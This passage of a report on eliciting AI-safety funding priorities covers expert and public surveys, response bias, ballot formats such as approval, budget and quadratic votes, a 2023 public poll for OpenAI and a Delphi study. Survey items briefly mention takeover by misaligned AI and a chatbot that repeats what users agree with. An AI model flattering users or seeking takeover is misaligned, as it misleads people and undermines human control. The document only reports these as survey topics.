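| Authors at six research venues | AI Impacts, 2024 edition | 19,874 | 1,580 | Company staff who don't publish |
| Authors and speakers at 21 conferences | McClain and colleagues | 7,933 | 1,013 | Anyone outside the United States |
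| Organisers' contacts | Justen and colleagues | 54 | 19 | Anyone the organisers don't know |
| Attendance at an event | 2026 summit | All attendees | 59 | People who doubt the risk |

The survey with the highest response rate in the table, 35%, also had the narrowest list. Justen and colleagues acknowledge that their list was narrow and advise readers to take the results as the views of experts "who are well-known to experienced CEA employees". A response rate measures only what share of the people on the list answered, so a high rate can't make up for a list that leaves people out.

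### The survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found participants for *What are AI researchers worried about?* through arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They identified 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted there between January 2020 and February 2024, chose 99,516 at random, and emailed them in the summer of 2024 without offering payment. The analysis covers 4,260 people in 92 countries, of whom 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 81% were men.

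O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of those invited, 5.3% finished it, and the 4,260 people included in the analysis make up 4.3%. Comparing surveys therefore requires checking which of these measures a published rate uses. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends a competing survey, gives a rate of 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey and 15% for AI Impacts' own 2023 survey.

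One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The largest were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, made up 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

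The 3.4% depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) have their own categories, and adding them to the 3.4% gives up to 12%, more than any single category in the table. But merging the misuse categories gives a larger share, because nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Misuse therefore ranks first whether or not related categories are merged.

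Nor does the result contradict AI Impacts, whose 2023 respondents gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A researcher can believe in a 5% chance of catastrophe and still write "fake news" when asked for a single worry. (The two organisations also disagree about what researchers are for. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating them as forecasters with privileged knowledge, because this hides how uncertain and divided they are.)

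The questionnaire had one question about money, on how government funding for AI should change in various areas. Respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education over military AI, which is little help to a funder choosing between safety projects.

### Low response

Survey answers don't show who chose not to reply. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are worried about AI. If 20% of the worried researchers and 8% of the others reply, the organisers get 40 worried answers and 64 unworried ones, and report that 38% of researchers are worried instead of 20%. Doubling both response rates would leave the 38% unchanged. Paying respondents helps if it brings in people who don't care about the subject. If payment raised the response rates to 24% among the worried and 20% among the others, the reported figure would fall to 23%.

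Organisers may detect non-response bias by comparing respondents with non-respondents, or keen respondents with indifferent ones. AI Impacts did both in 2023. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as in the whole sample. This is good evidence that worried enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% figure. It's weaker evidence about people who avoid such surveys because they think the results help a cause they oppose. In 2024, two of the 12 non-respondents who explained themselves gave reasons of this kind, but 12 explanations are far too few to show how common such reasons are.

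AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people interested in risk would not be more likely to open the questionnaire. Pew first offered no payment and got very few responses. It then offered a $25 gift card to a random half of 400 experts and, based on the results, extended the offer to everyone. The final response rate was about 13%.

At $50 each, 2,778 respondents cost AI Impacts about $139,000. One critic proposed inviting 4,000 randomly chosen people and offering each $100. If 30% accepted, the organisers would get 1,200 answers for $120,000, with less room for bias. Most funders would do better with that design, since 1,200 answers are plenty for a general question and a larger sample doesn't in itself reduce bias. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 edition the largest survey of AI researchers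 at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

### Specialists who rate only their own field

Many expert surveys let people rate only what they know, as IAPS did. But one group may rate everything higher than another does, and most people may favour their own field. If each group rates only its own field, nobody can separate these tendencies from real differences between fields.

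Cross-rating, in which respondents also rate some fields that aren't theirs, makes the separation possible. In this invented example, equal numbers of specialists in computer security and in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) rate both fields from 1 to 5:

| | Rating of security | Rating of interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Security specialists | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Interpretability specialists | 3.6 | 4.2 |

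When each group rates its own field, security scores 4.6 and interpretability 4.2. But security specialists put their own field only 0.2 ahead of the other, while interpretability specialists put theirs 0.6 ahead. If both groups add the same bonus to their own field, that bonus must be 0.4. Without it, interpretability is 0.2 ahead, and security specialists rate both fields 0.6 higher than interpretability specialists do, which is why security seemed to be ahead.

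Part of the 0.4 may reflect insiders' knowledge rather than favouritism, since they have seen promising work that outsiders haven't. So it's safer to publish insiders' and outsiders' ratings side by side than to subtract the 0.4 without saying so.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, suggests that insiders aren't always more alarmed than outsiders. Its experts rated the severity of risks only in their own fields, but everyone chose three top concerns from all 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th on severity but eighth among the top concerns. The two questions were different, so familiarity may not fully explain the gap. The study suggests that some risks outside people's expertise are more salient to them, or that experts weigh concerns the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

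### Panels drawn from one community

Panelists from one community tend to give similar answers to questions that divide everyone else. The 59 people who let the Summit on Existential Security publish their answers in February 2026 gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Researchers in the latest edition of AI Impacts' survey gave a median of 10% on a similar question, according to Portfolio. Half of the summit's estimates for when AI could take over more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy fell between 2031 and 2036.

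People who share a worldview can still disagree widely about a budget. Justen and colleagues asked their 19 respondents what share of the effective altruism community's money and talent should go to AI safety, with 30% as the assumed starting point. The answers ranged from about 20% to 100%.

The summit's organisers asked respondents whether the community working on existential risks should spend more or less "on the current margin" on each type of risk, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Risks from people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more spent on them. Takeover by misaligned AI, the field's traditional concern, scored −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on this takeover risk, and those who expected AGI later leaned towards spending less.

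Respondents could name up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, with 15%. IAPS could not have found this because its list contained only technical work.

In the comments on the results, one reader objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the group arguing for more work on human takeover, and then presented the poll results as agreement among "leaders and key thinkers" in AI safety. The reader guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. The reader also found the question about margins confusing, because some people may have voted to expand everything while others divided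 a fixed sum.

The survey report's author agreed that the event selected for concern about existential risk, and that some people had answered after reading the memos. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at first and soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted memos did less well. Many attendees would have thought about these questions long before. The author also thought it likely that many had answered before engaging with the memos or seeing the full agenda, but lacked complete data to confirm this. The author defended the headline's summary of agreement as roughly accurate and said that the main lesson was how widely the leaders' views ranged.

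The author seems to have the better case about the memos. The memos would have had to win over at least 14 of the 43 supporters of more work on human takeover to create that majority. The organisers could check this by comparing answers from before and after the memos went out, if the survey software recorded the time of each answer. Anyone planning a similar event should close the survey before circulating anything.

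The headline is harder to defend because "Attendees agree" was accurate for human takeover, but calling the attendees the field's leaders implied much more. The list of "areas of broad consensus" also came from attendees' memos, not survey questions, so nobody voted on its claim that the field is shorter on talent than on money.

Another commenter named five groups with their own views of the risk, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. That suggests setting a quota for each school of thought and inviting each school's best-known critics of the majority view. A published list of invitees would let outsiders judge the balance. If some invitees need anonymity, a count by employer and school of thought would be enough.

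Quotas can change a ranking. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry. With equal numbers of women and men, bias would rise to about 6% and move from eighth place to fifth, if the other figures stayed the same. Without a census of researchers, though, someone has to decide the right mix and should explain the choice.

### Where the public and experts part

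McClain and colleagues put the same questions to the public and to 1,013 American AI experts in the second half of 2024.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
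| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

The public and experts disagree far more about the benefits of AI than about its dangers. On this evidence, a funder who asked experts instead of the public would still rank inaccurate information at the top but would rank job losses much lower.

Part of the difference in optimism comes from who the experts are. Among them, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' figure would drop from 56% to about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. Experts' views also varied by employer. At universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies.

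O'Donovan and colleagues found much the same pattern when they compared the researchers they surveyed with British polls from 2023. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, against 28% of the public. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social contact. The comparison is looser than Pew's because the researchers came from all over the world and answered up to a year later than the public.

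All of these answers predate the AI incidents of summer 2026, and opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is close to the 64% of Americans who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, although thinking the pace is too fast isn't quite the same as wanting to slow down. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. But Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others, which was also the researchers' leading worry in 2024.

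The public and experts still seem to have different priorities on the economy and politics. Americans fear what AI might do to either the economy or politics more than they fear cyberterrorism, according to a Chapman University survey in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The Delphi experts' most common top concern was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), though concentration of power came second (23.5%).

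### The case for each

AI Impacts makes a modest case for asking experts. It argues that every AI policy depends on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guesses. It also values expert surveys because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. AI Impacts admits that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, and its own data on tasks and occupations confirm this.

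O'Donovan and colleagues add that people with a financial or political stake in a technology deserve scepticism, and that earlier research predicts more doubt among those closest to a technology than among those one step away. If that's right, a funder that picks confident experts may be picking the wrong ones. A panellist's track record would be better evidence than their job title. The Forecasting Research Institute collects specific predictions about AI from experts, practised forecasters and the public, and later checks their accuracy (Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article). A funder could do this on a small scale by asking panellists to predict the results of grants it has already made, and giving more weight to those whose predictions are most accurate.

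Supporters of public panels argue that specialists have defined the problem too narrowly. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* says that the leading AI companies concentrate on keeping systems under control, but even a perfectly controllable system can put people out of work and shift income from labour to capital. It draws on a survey in 11 countries in which demand for strict rules on AI at work was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created jobs. The respondents took account of the circumstances, which suggests that the public doesn't merely react to frightening headlines.

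The argument is persuasive about values, but a funder also needs forecasts of what a grant would achieve. Those are hard for the public to make, and a third of the people Pew surveyed weren't sure whether AI would help or harm them personally. If the public's main concern is job losses, the best response may be retraining or a change in tax law, neither of which would appear on a list of AI safety projects.

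## Ballot formats: ratings, rankings, pairs, points and budgets

One person with fixed opinions can seem to recommend different grants depending on the ballot format. Suppose a funder has $10 million and four research areas to choose from, each of which needs a fixed sum. Ruth, an invented specialist, has a view of how much good each area would do if it got its money. The table expresses that view as shares of 100. (A real funder can't see these numbers and has to infer them from a ballot.)

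| Area | Cost | Good done, in Ruth's view | Good per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 million | 36 | 18.0 |
| B | $5 million | 20 | 4.0 |
| C | $6 million | 27 | 4.5 |
| D | $3 million | 17 | 5.7 |

The four areas cost $16 million together, so at least one of them has to go without.

### Ratings, rankings and approvals

On a rating scale from 1 to 5, Ruth might give A and C a 5 and B and D a 4, because she thinks all four are worth funding. She has then supported $16 million of work, and the funder can't tell from her ballot what to drop. Nor does it show which of two areas with the same rating she prefers. But ratings take only a few seconds each, and nobody has to see the whole list, so IAPS could spread 105 areas over 53 people. Ratings can also show that a respondent thinks every option is poor, which no purely comparative format can do.

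If Ruth ranks the areas by the good they would do, she writes A, C, B, D. Ranking stops her from favouring everything, but it hides how far apart the areas are. A leads C by 9 points and B leads D by 3, yet each gap appears as one place. Ranking also gets harder as the list grows, so organisers often ask only for the top few. If Ruth ranks by value for money instead, D moves from last place to second because it is cheap, and her order becomes A, D, C, B. If organisers write only "rank these areas", each respondent has to decide whether cost counts.

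On an approval ballot, respondents tick the options they support, usually up to a fixed number, K. If Ruth has two ticks, she chooses A and C, which together cost $8 million. If she has three, she adds B, which brings the total to $13 million, more than the funder has. The ballot is quick to fill in, but it doesn't record how respondents rank the options they tick or how strongly they support them.

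The number of projects each voter can tick, K, can change the outcome. Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, used ranked ballots from 31 participatory budgeting elections, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. They worked out which projects would have won if each voter had ticked only her top K, for K from 1 to 5. The budgets for K = 1 and K = 5 scored 0.76 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

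In a variant called threshold approval, respondents tick every option they think is worth at least a stated amount. If the threshold is 20 points out of 100, Ruth ticks A, B and C. This is harder than it looks because she first has to divide the 100 points in her head.

### Pairs and best-worst choice

In a pairwise survey, Ruth sees two areas and picks one. Four areas make six pairs, and her six answers would reproduce her ranking. The 105 areas in the IAPS survey would make 5,460 pairs. With a list that long, each respondent sees only a small selection of pairs, and the organisers combine the answers. Each choice is easy, and people can stop whenever they like. But a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one, and the answers don't show whether either area deserves any money.

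A ballot can include cost in the wording of its question. Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting*, asked city voters which of two projects would bring the community more benefit per dollar. If asked this, Ruth would choose D over either B or C.

Pairwise comparisons may not be useful where options can carry equal weight and a gain for one is not a loss for another, according to *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024). Judging the severity of several risks is one such task, since two risks can be equally bad. Pairs are a more natural choice for dividing a fixed budget, because more money for one option leaves less for the others.

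With best-worst choice, respondents see a small set of options, often four, and mark the best and the worst. Ruth marks A as best and D as worst. Those two answers rank five of the six pairs. The remaining pair is B and C, the two areas the funder can't afford together. A longer list needs several sets. With 20 areas, ten sets of four would show each area twice. The simplest score is the number of times people marked an option best minus the number of times they marked it worst. Reading four descriptions takes longer than reading two, but each screen gives more information. As with pairs, someone who likes all four options and someone who dislikes all four can give identical answers.

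### Points, quadratic votes and budgets

If Ruth divides 100 points among the areas, say 36, 20, 27 and 17, the funder learns how strongly she favours each. Few people have opinions this precise, though, and a respondent who expects A to win anyway might move points from A to other areas. Points also don't reflect how much money each area needs. If the funder split its $10 million in proportion to Ruth's points, A would get $3.6 million, although it needs only $2 million, and C would get $2.7 million, less than half its cost.

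Quadratic voting gives each respondent a stock of credits, and each further vote for the same option takes more credits than the last. Casting v votes takes v squared credits, so one vote takes 1, two take 4 and three take 9. Ruth can use all 100 of her credits to cast 8 votes for A (64 credits) and 6 for C (36 credits). The eighth vote for A alone uses 15 credits. If she gives up one vote for A and one for C, she frees 26 credits, enough for 4 votes for B and 3 for D. Her ballot of 7, 4, 5 and 3 votes is then roughly proportional to her 36, 20, 27 and 17.

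That is the purpose of the rising price. A respondent who cares intensely about A can still put everything on it, but gets only 10 votes for her 100 credits, compared with the 19 she gets by spreading them. With ordinary points, concentrating costs nothing. The price of a vote has no connection with the price of a project, however, so the ballot still doesn't reflect the fact that C costs three times as much as A. Respondents also have to learn an unfamiliar rule, and most will need software to do the squares. (Quadratic funding, a way of matching donations, uses related mathematics for a different purpose.)

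A budget ballot, also called a knapsack vote, lets respondents choose any set of options that fits the money available. B and C together cost $11 million, so one of them has to go. Choosing C also means losing A or D, because only $4 million remains. Ruth therefore has three serious choices:

| Set | Cost | Good done, in Ruth's view |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D | $10 million | 73 |
| A and C | $8 million | 63 |
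| C and D | $9 million | 44 |

On the budget ballot, she picks A, B and D and leaves out C, her second favourite. On the approval ballot with two ticks, she ticked C but not B. The budget ballot records what she would do in the funder's place, which is usually what a funder wants to know. It doesn't record which of the three areas she values most, or whether she left C out because it was weak or because it was expensive.

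It also depends heavily on the cost estimates. If C cost $5 million instead of $6 million, A, C and D would fit the budget exactly and score 80, so Ruth would swap B for C. A city can get a quote for a playground, but the cost of a research area is often a round number that somebody chose, so it would be worth running the ballot with two sets of costs. If an area can use almost any sum, respondents could instead assign dollars to it directly, up to a ceiling. A grant recommender could go further and draw a curve of marginal value for each option.

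Goel and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for budget ballots. They prove that a voter can't gain by misreporting her preferences if she cares only about getting as many dollars as possible where she wanted them, and if the funder can fund projects in part. When projects are all-or-nothing, the guarantee holds only approximately. Even with partial funding, two voters who coordinate can sometimes gain by misreporting.

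### How pairwise choices become scores

Pairwise answers need more processing than the others before anyone can interpret them. The usual method comes from *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012). A wiki survey lets respondents add options for later respondents to judge, and Salganik and Levy built All Our Ideas, a free website for running such surveys. An option's score is the percentage chance that it beats another option chosen at random, for a respondent chosen at random. If A beats B 80% of the time, C 60% and D 70%, A's score is the average, 70. A score of 50 means an option wins as often as it loses.

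Nobody answers every pair, so Salganik and Levy's full method estimates how much each respondent values each option. It assumes that the wider the gap between two values, the more likely the respondent is to pick the option they value more. A computer then searches for the values that best fit the observed choices. For someone who answered only a few pairs, it relies mostly on other people's answers, assuming that opinions of each option follow a bell curve. It then calculates how likely each respondent is to prefer an option to each of the others, and averages the results.

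This took hours to compute, so the website used a simpler formula:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) ÷ (wins + losses + 2)

An option that nobody has judged has a score of 50. One win and no losses raises it to 67, so a score means little unless the number of votes is reported with it.

Salganik and Levy fault the formula for giving someone who answers 100 pairs 100 times the influence of someone who answers one, and for ignoring which opponents an option faced. Suppose A appears in 100 pairs and, by chance, 80 of them are against C, its strongest rival, with 10 each against B and D. At the winning rates above, A wins 63 and loses 37, so its score is 63 instead of 70, although nobody's opinion has changed. In both surveys they examined, though, the simple scores were close to those from the full method, with a correlation of about 0.95.

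New York City's government ran one of those surveys in 2010 and 2011 to collect ideas for a greener city, starting with 25 ideas of its own. Over four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and suggested enough usable ideas to raise the total to 269. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants, as did seven of the top ten in a similar survey on education by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The participants' ideas scored lower on average than the officials' ideas, but there were many more of them and their quality varied more, so they included most of the highest-scoring ideas. Salganik and Levy had not yet tested whether respondents give the same answer to the same pair twice, or whether their choices are consistent with one another.

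### The 2023 poll for OpenAI

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, used All Our Ideas to ask Americans what they wanted from AI safety (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would join a discussion with participants and respond to the findings.

The organisers recruited 1,000 people who matched the US population on age, gender, income and region, and told them that the results would inform decisions at leading AI companies. Over two weeks, participants chose between pairs of statements about what they would "want to make sure" of for AI to be safe for the public, and could also submit their own. Of the 136 statements, the organisers supplied 92, covering kinds of harm, who is affected, and how to measure and reduce risks. Participants added the other 44, which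 passed moderation.

The organisers set moderation rules in advance that excluded duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements. The rules also excluded statements the organisers couldn't act on, such as one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. That is reasonable if the aim is to advise an AI company, but a government would probably want to know how participants voted on such a statement.

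| Five highest and five lowest statements, in paraphrase | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI systems and don't over-rely on them | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful answers | 64 |
| AI helps people and doesn't hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive ends, and developers are open about what each part does | 63 |
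| People don't get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| The model repeats what the user will agree with | 37 |
| AI is regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI systems can speak as freely as people | 33 |
| Regulations and disclaimers go, and AI runs wild | 20 |

(The statement about repeating what the user agrees with probably lacks a "not". If participants saw it as published, its low score means that they dislike flattery from a chatbot.)

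Participants wrote all of the top five statements, even though the organisers' statements outnumbered theirs by two to one. If every statement had had the same chance of a top place, this would have happened about three times in a thousand. In New York, participants did well partly because they wrote more of the statements, but that can't explain the result here. Breadth may have helped, though a single poll is weak evidence for that.

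Hardly anyone objects to a statement that AI should help people and not hurt them, while a statement about romantic attachment to chatbots matters only to some people. Salganik and Levy report something similar from the OECD survey, where an official remarked that the top priorities were worded as principles.

The differences near the top are small, and the scores were published without margins of error. If each statement had appeared in 200 pairs, the margin would have been about 7 points, too wide to separate first place from fifth.

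The Collective Intelligence Project also sorted the statements into 15 categories. (The category sizes add up to 166, so some statements presumably belong to more than one.) The three categories with the highest average scores were oversight, understanding and governance. Misuse came fourth, the highest of the specific kinds of risk. Risks from advanced AI came sixth, and objections to heavy-handed regulation came last. The project concluded from this that people want regulation, care more about good governance than about any one risk, want to avoid over-relying on technology they don't understand, and worry about misuse.

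Some of these findings are better supported than others. Participants clearly rejected leaving AI unchecked, but they also gave a low score to regulating it like nuclear weapons, so the poll shows support for some regulation but not how much. The preference for governance over specific risks may partly be a preference for general statements over narrow ones. The winning statement on over-reliance also mentioned public understanding, so people could have voted for it because of either. Statements about a similar worry, AI's effect on people's own thinking, came 12th of the 15 categories.

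Six participants then met OpenAI for a roundtable. The organisers had contacted the first few volunteers and spoken briefly with them to check that they were serious, so they weren't representative of the 1,000. The six explained what over-reliance meant to them. One compared AI to satellite navigation, which has made people stop memorising routes, and saw herself becoming dependent. Another feared that governments would rely on AI for decisions until people lost control over their lives. The participants also wanted plainer information about how chatbots work.

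The project made six recommendations: monitor the effects of models after release, create tests for over-reliance, show that usage rules are enforced, share data on how people use the models, invest in public understanding, and set up more forums for public input. It designed the poll to find out which risks need tests, but most of the leading concerns were about governance, and only one recommendation was for a new kind of test.

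OpenAI replied that it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and attended the roundtable. It agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer account, and pointed to existing work, including material on AI literacy and grants to ten teams working on public input. It committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations but named no sum, deadline or specific test. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), from the organisation behind the voting platform, calls the result a defensible ranking that AI companies could use. The ranking could help a company decide what to look into, but it can't guide a budget because none of the 136 statements included a cost and many described things no one could buy.

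### Experiments that compare formats

Most of the evidence on how formats compare comes from participatory budgeting, some of it from real elections on a voting website that Stanford researchers run for local governments. After casting an official ballot, voters could fill in another for research. Goel and colleagues used these extra ballots to compare approval ballots, budget ballots and value-for-money pairs in several American cities. Gelauff and Goel later compared approval and budget ballots from the same voters in 17 elections, with 141 to 940 voters in each. These voters had a stake in the result, but those who filled in a second ballot may be keener than the rest, and they already knew the projects.

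Other researchers paid online participants to vote in invented situations. Benadè, Itzhak and colleagues (*Efficiency and Usability of Participatory Budgeting Methods*) asked more than 1,200 people to imagine being stranded on a desert island and to choose from ten items within a total weight limit. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (*Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, 2023) gave more than 1,800 people 10 or 20 projects from real city elections. They assigned about 75 people to each combination of six formats and four elections, so nobody had practised on another format.

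**Effort.** Goel and colleagues report these median times:

| | Boston, 2015 (10 projects) | Cambridge, 2015 (23 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, as the official ballot | 61 seconds | 213 seconds |
| Budget ballot, afterwards | 70 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Four value-for-money pairs, afterwards | 14 seconds | 53 seconds |

The times for the later ballots understate how long those ballots take on their own, because voters had already read about the projects. When Boston made the budget ballot official in 2016, again with ten projects, the median time was 86 seconds, which is longer than the 61 seconds for approval but still a small burden on voters.

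In both online experiments, participants completed approval ballots quickly but took a long time to rank a whole list by value for money. This is consistent with how quickly voters in Boston and Cambridge compared pairs, since judging which of two projects offers more per dollar is much easier than sorting twenty. The evidence is less clear on whether budget ballots discourage voters. Gelauff and Goel found that about four percentage points more voters abandoned the ballot in elections that used them, but cities that choose this format may differ in other ways. Where the website assigned the research ballot at random, fewer people abandoned budget ballots than rankings.

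**Consistency.** Benadè and colleagues compared people's ballots with the points the same people gave each item, and approval ballots matched best. Fairstein and colleagues asked participants simple questions about the ballot they had just cast. Those who had divided points did worst, although they had rated the format as quite easy. A pilot should therefore test what people can recall as well as ask how they found the task. Opinions about how well a format captures one's preferences are also unreliable, since participants rated approval the least expressive format in the desert-island experiment and the most expressive in the city-projects experiment.

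Voters tend to pick cheaper projects on budget ballots than on approval ballots. In the four elections for which Goel and colleagues give figures, the average winning project cost between 15% and 27% of the budget under approval and between 10% and 18% under the budget ballot. Gelauff and Goel found the same tendency in individual ballots. The average chosen project was significantly more expensive under approval in 13 of the 17 elections, cheaper in two, and about the same in two. The most expensive project each voter chose showed no such pattern, so voters seem to keep an expensive favourite and choose cheaper projects for the rest.

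Some of this difference comes from arithmetic rather than thrift. Gelauff and Goel derived approval and budget ballots from the same rankings, and the approval ballots still tended to favour costlier projects. Ruth's ballots differ in the same way, although her opinions never changed. The two areas she approved cost $4 million on average, and the three on her budget ballot cost $3.3 million on average.

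Fairstein and colleagues found that the ballot format often changed which projects won under the usual rule, which funds projects in order of votes until the money runs out. Under another rule, the method of equal shares, the winners were almost the same whatever the format. A funder should choose the format and the rule together.

**Whether the chosen set is better** is harder to measure. Goel and colleagues compared each ballot's winning set with voters' pairwise choices about value for money. The budget ballot's set agreed with those choices more often than the approval ballot's did, clearly in Cambridge but by a margin small enough to be due to chance in Boston. The test somewhat favours the budget ballot, because the budget ballot and the pairwise choices both draw voters' attention to cost. Goel and colleagues don't claim that budget ballots produce more benefit for society.

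Benadè and colleagues compared each winning set with the best possible one, judged by the points other participants gave. Approval came within 0.5% of the best, while ranking by value fell 8% short. But participants' five favourite items weighed a total of 31 pounds, less than half of the 65-pound limit, so people with five ticks were unlikely to choose badly. Approval is more likely to mislead when the favourites are expensive, as C is for Ruth. Much security work in AI safety is also expensive.

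Theory has been a poor guide to which format works best in practice. In *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, Benade, Nath and colleagues (2017) concluded that threshold approval was superior to budget ballots and rankings. But threshold approval had no clear advantage in either online experiment.

None of these experiments used AI safety options or required participants to judge research whose benefits may take years to appear or whose cost was a guess. It is therefore untested whether specialists would choose cheaper research areas on a budget ballot, find approval ballots easiest, or divide points as inconsistently as the online participants did. The experiments also left out quadratic voting and best-worst choice, so the case made here for those two formats is based on how they work, not on measured effort or consistency. A funder could test some of this cheaply by giving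 random halves of its panel different formats and comparing the sets they choose.

### Which format for which purpose

| Purpose | Format | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cut down a long list when each person knows only part of it | Rating | Most options may score high |
| Order a few options of similar cost | Full ranking | Hides how far apart the options are |
| Get a quick vote from many people on a short list | Approval, up to K options | The result changes with K, and costly options tend to do well |
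| Collect new ideas and order a long list | Pairs | Broad statements may beat specific ones, and late additions may have few votes |
| Order a medium-length list with few respondents | Best-worst choice | Can't show that all the options are good or all are poor |
| Learn how strongly specialists favour each option | Division of points | People find it hard to do consistently |
| Measure strength of feeling while discouraging people from putting everything on one option | Quadratic voting | Unfamiliar, and needs software |
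| Choose a set of projects with known costs | Budget ballot | A small error in a cost can change the set |
| Approximate a budget ballot on paper | Ranking of the top few by value for money | Slow if people must rank the whole list |

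## Delphi rounds, workshops and citizen deliberation

Suppose five specialists estimate what share of a problem $10 million would solve, and they answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 2%. The average in a one-off survey would be 0.56%, which isn't close to any of their answers. If the fifth specialist misread the question and assumed $10 million a year for ten years, her answer should come down to about 0.2%, and so should the average. If she knows of a new method that the others haven't heard of, they should probably move towards her. The funder can't tell which explanation is right without asking her why she said 2%.

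Discussion lets people agree on what terms mean, hear one another's reasons and revise their answers. But it takes more time than a survey, and people can change their minds for bad reasons. Experts can exchange reasons in writing, through a Delphi study, or in person at a conference. The main options for the public are deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies.

### The 2026 Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts see one another's answers and reasons without names, which should make it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or to admit a mistake.

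*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* applied this method to 24 risks. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland led the study. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for it and reviewed the design but, according to the team, did not influence the analysis.

The team recruited 272 experts in 37 countries through direct invitations, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public sign-up form. Each needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. University staff were the largest group. Only nine experts said they worked for a leading AI company, and only 12 for a government.

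The study had three rounds:

1. In September 2025, experts chose the risks they knew about, rated them and could explain their ratings.
2. In October, they saw charts of the first-round answers along with other experts' comments, and could revise their own ratings.
3. In November, they did the same with the second-round results.

The study's examples of feedback include the panel's severity ratings only in the third round, so experts may have had just one chance to revise their own ratings after seeing them.

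Experts made 30 judgments about each risk: its severity in two scenarios, the vulnerability of seven groups (such as AI developers and users) and 14 economic sectors, and how responsible each of the seven groups was for addressing it. Experts claimed knowledge of about eight risks on average, so a typical expert faced roughly 250 judgments, though the questionnaire carried earlier answers forward. Despite this workload, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds.

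To rate severity, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
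| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
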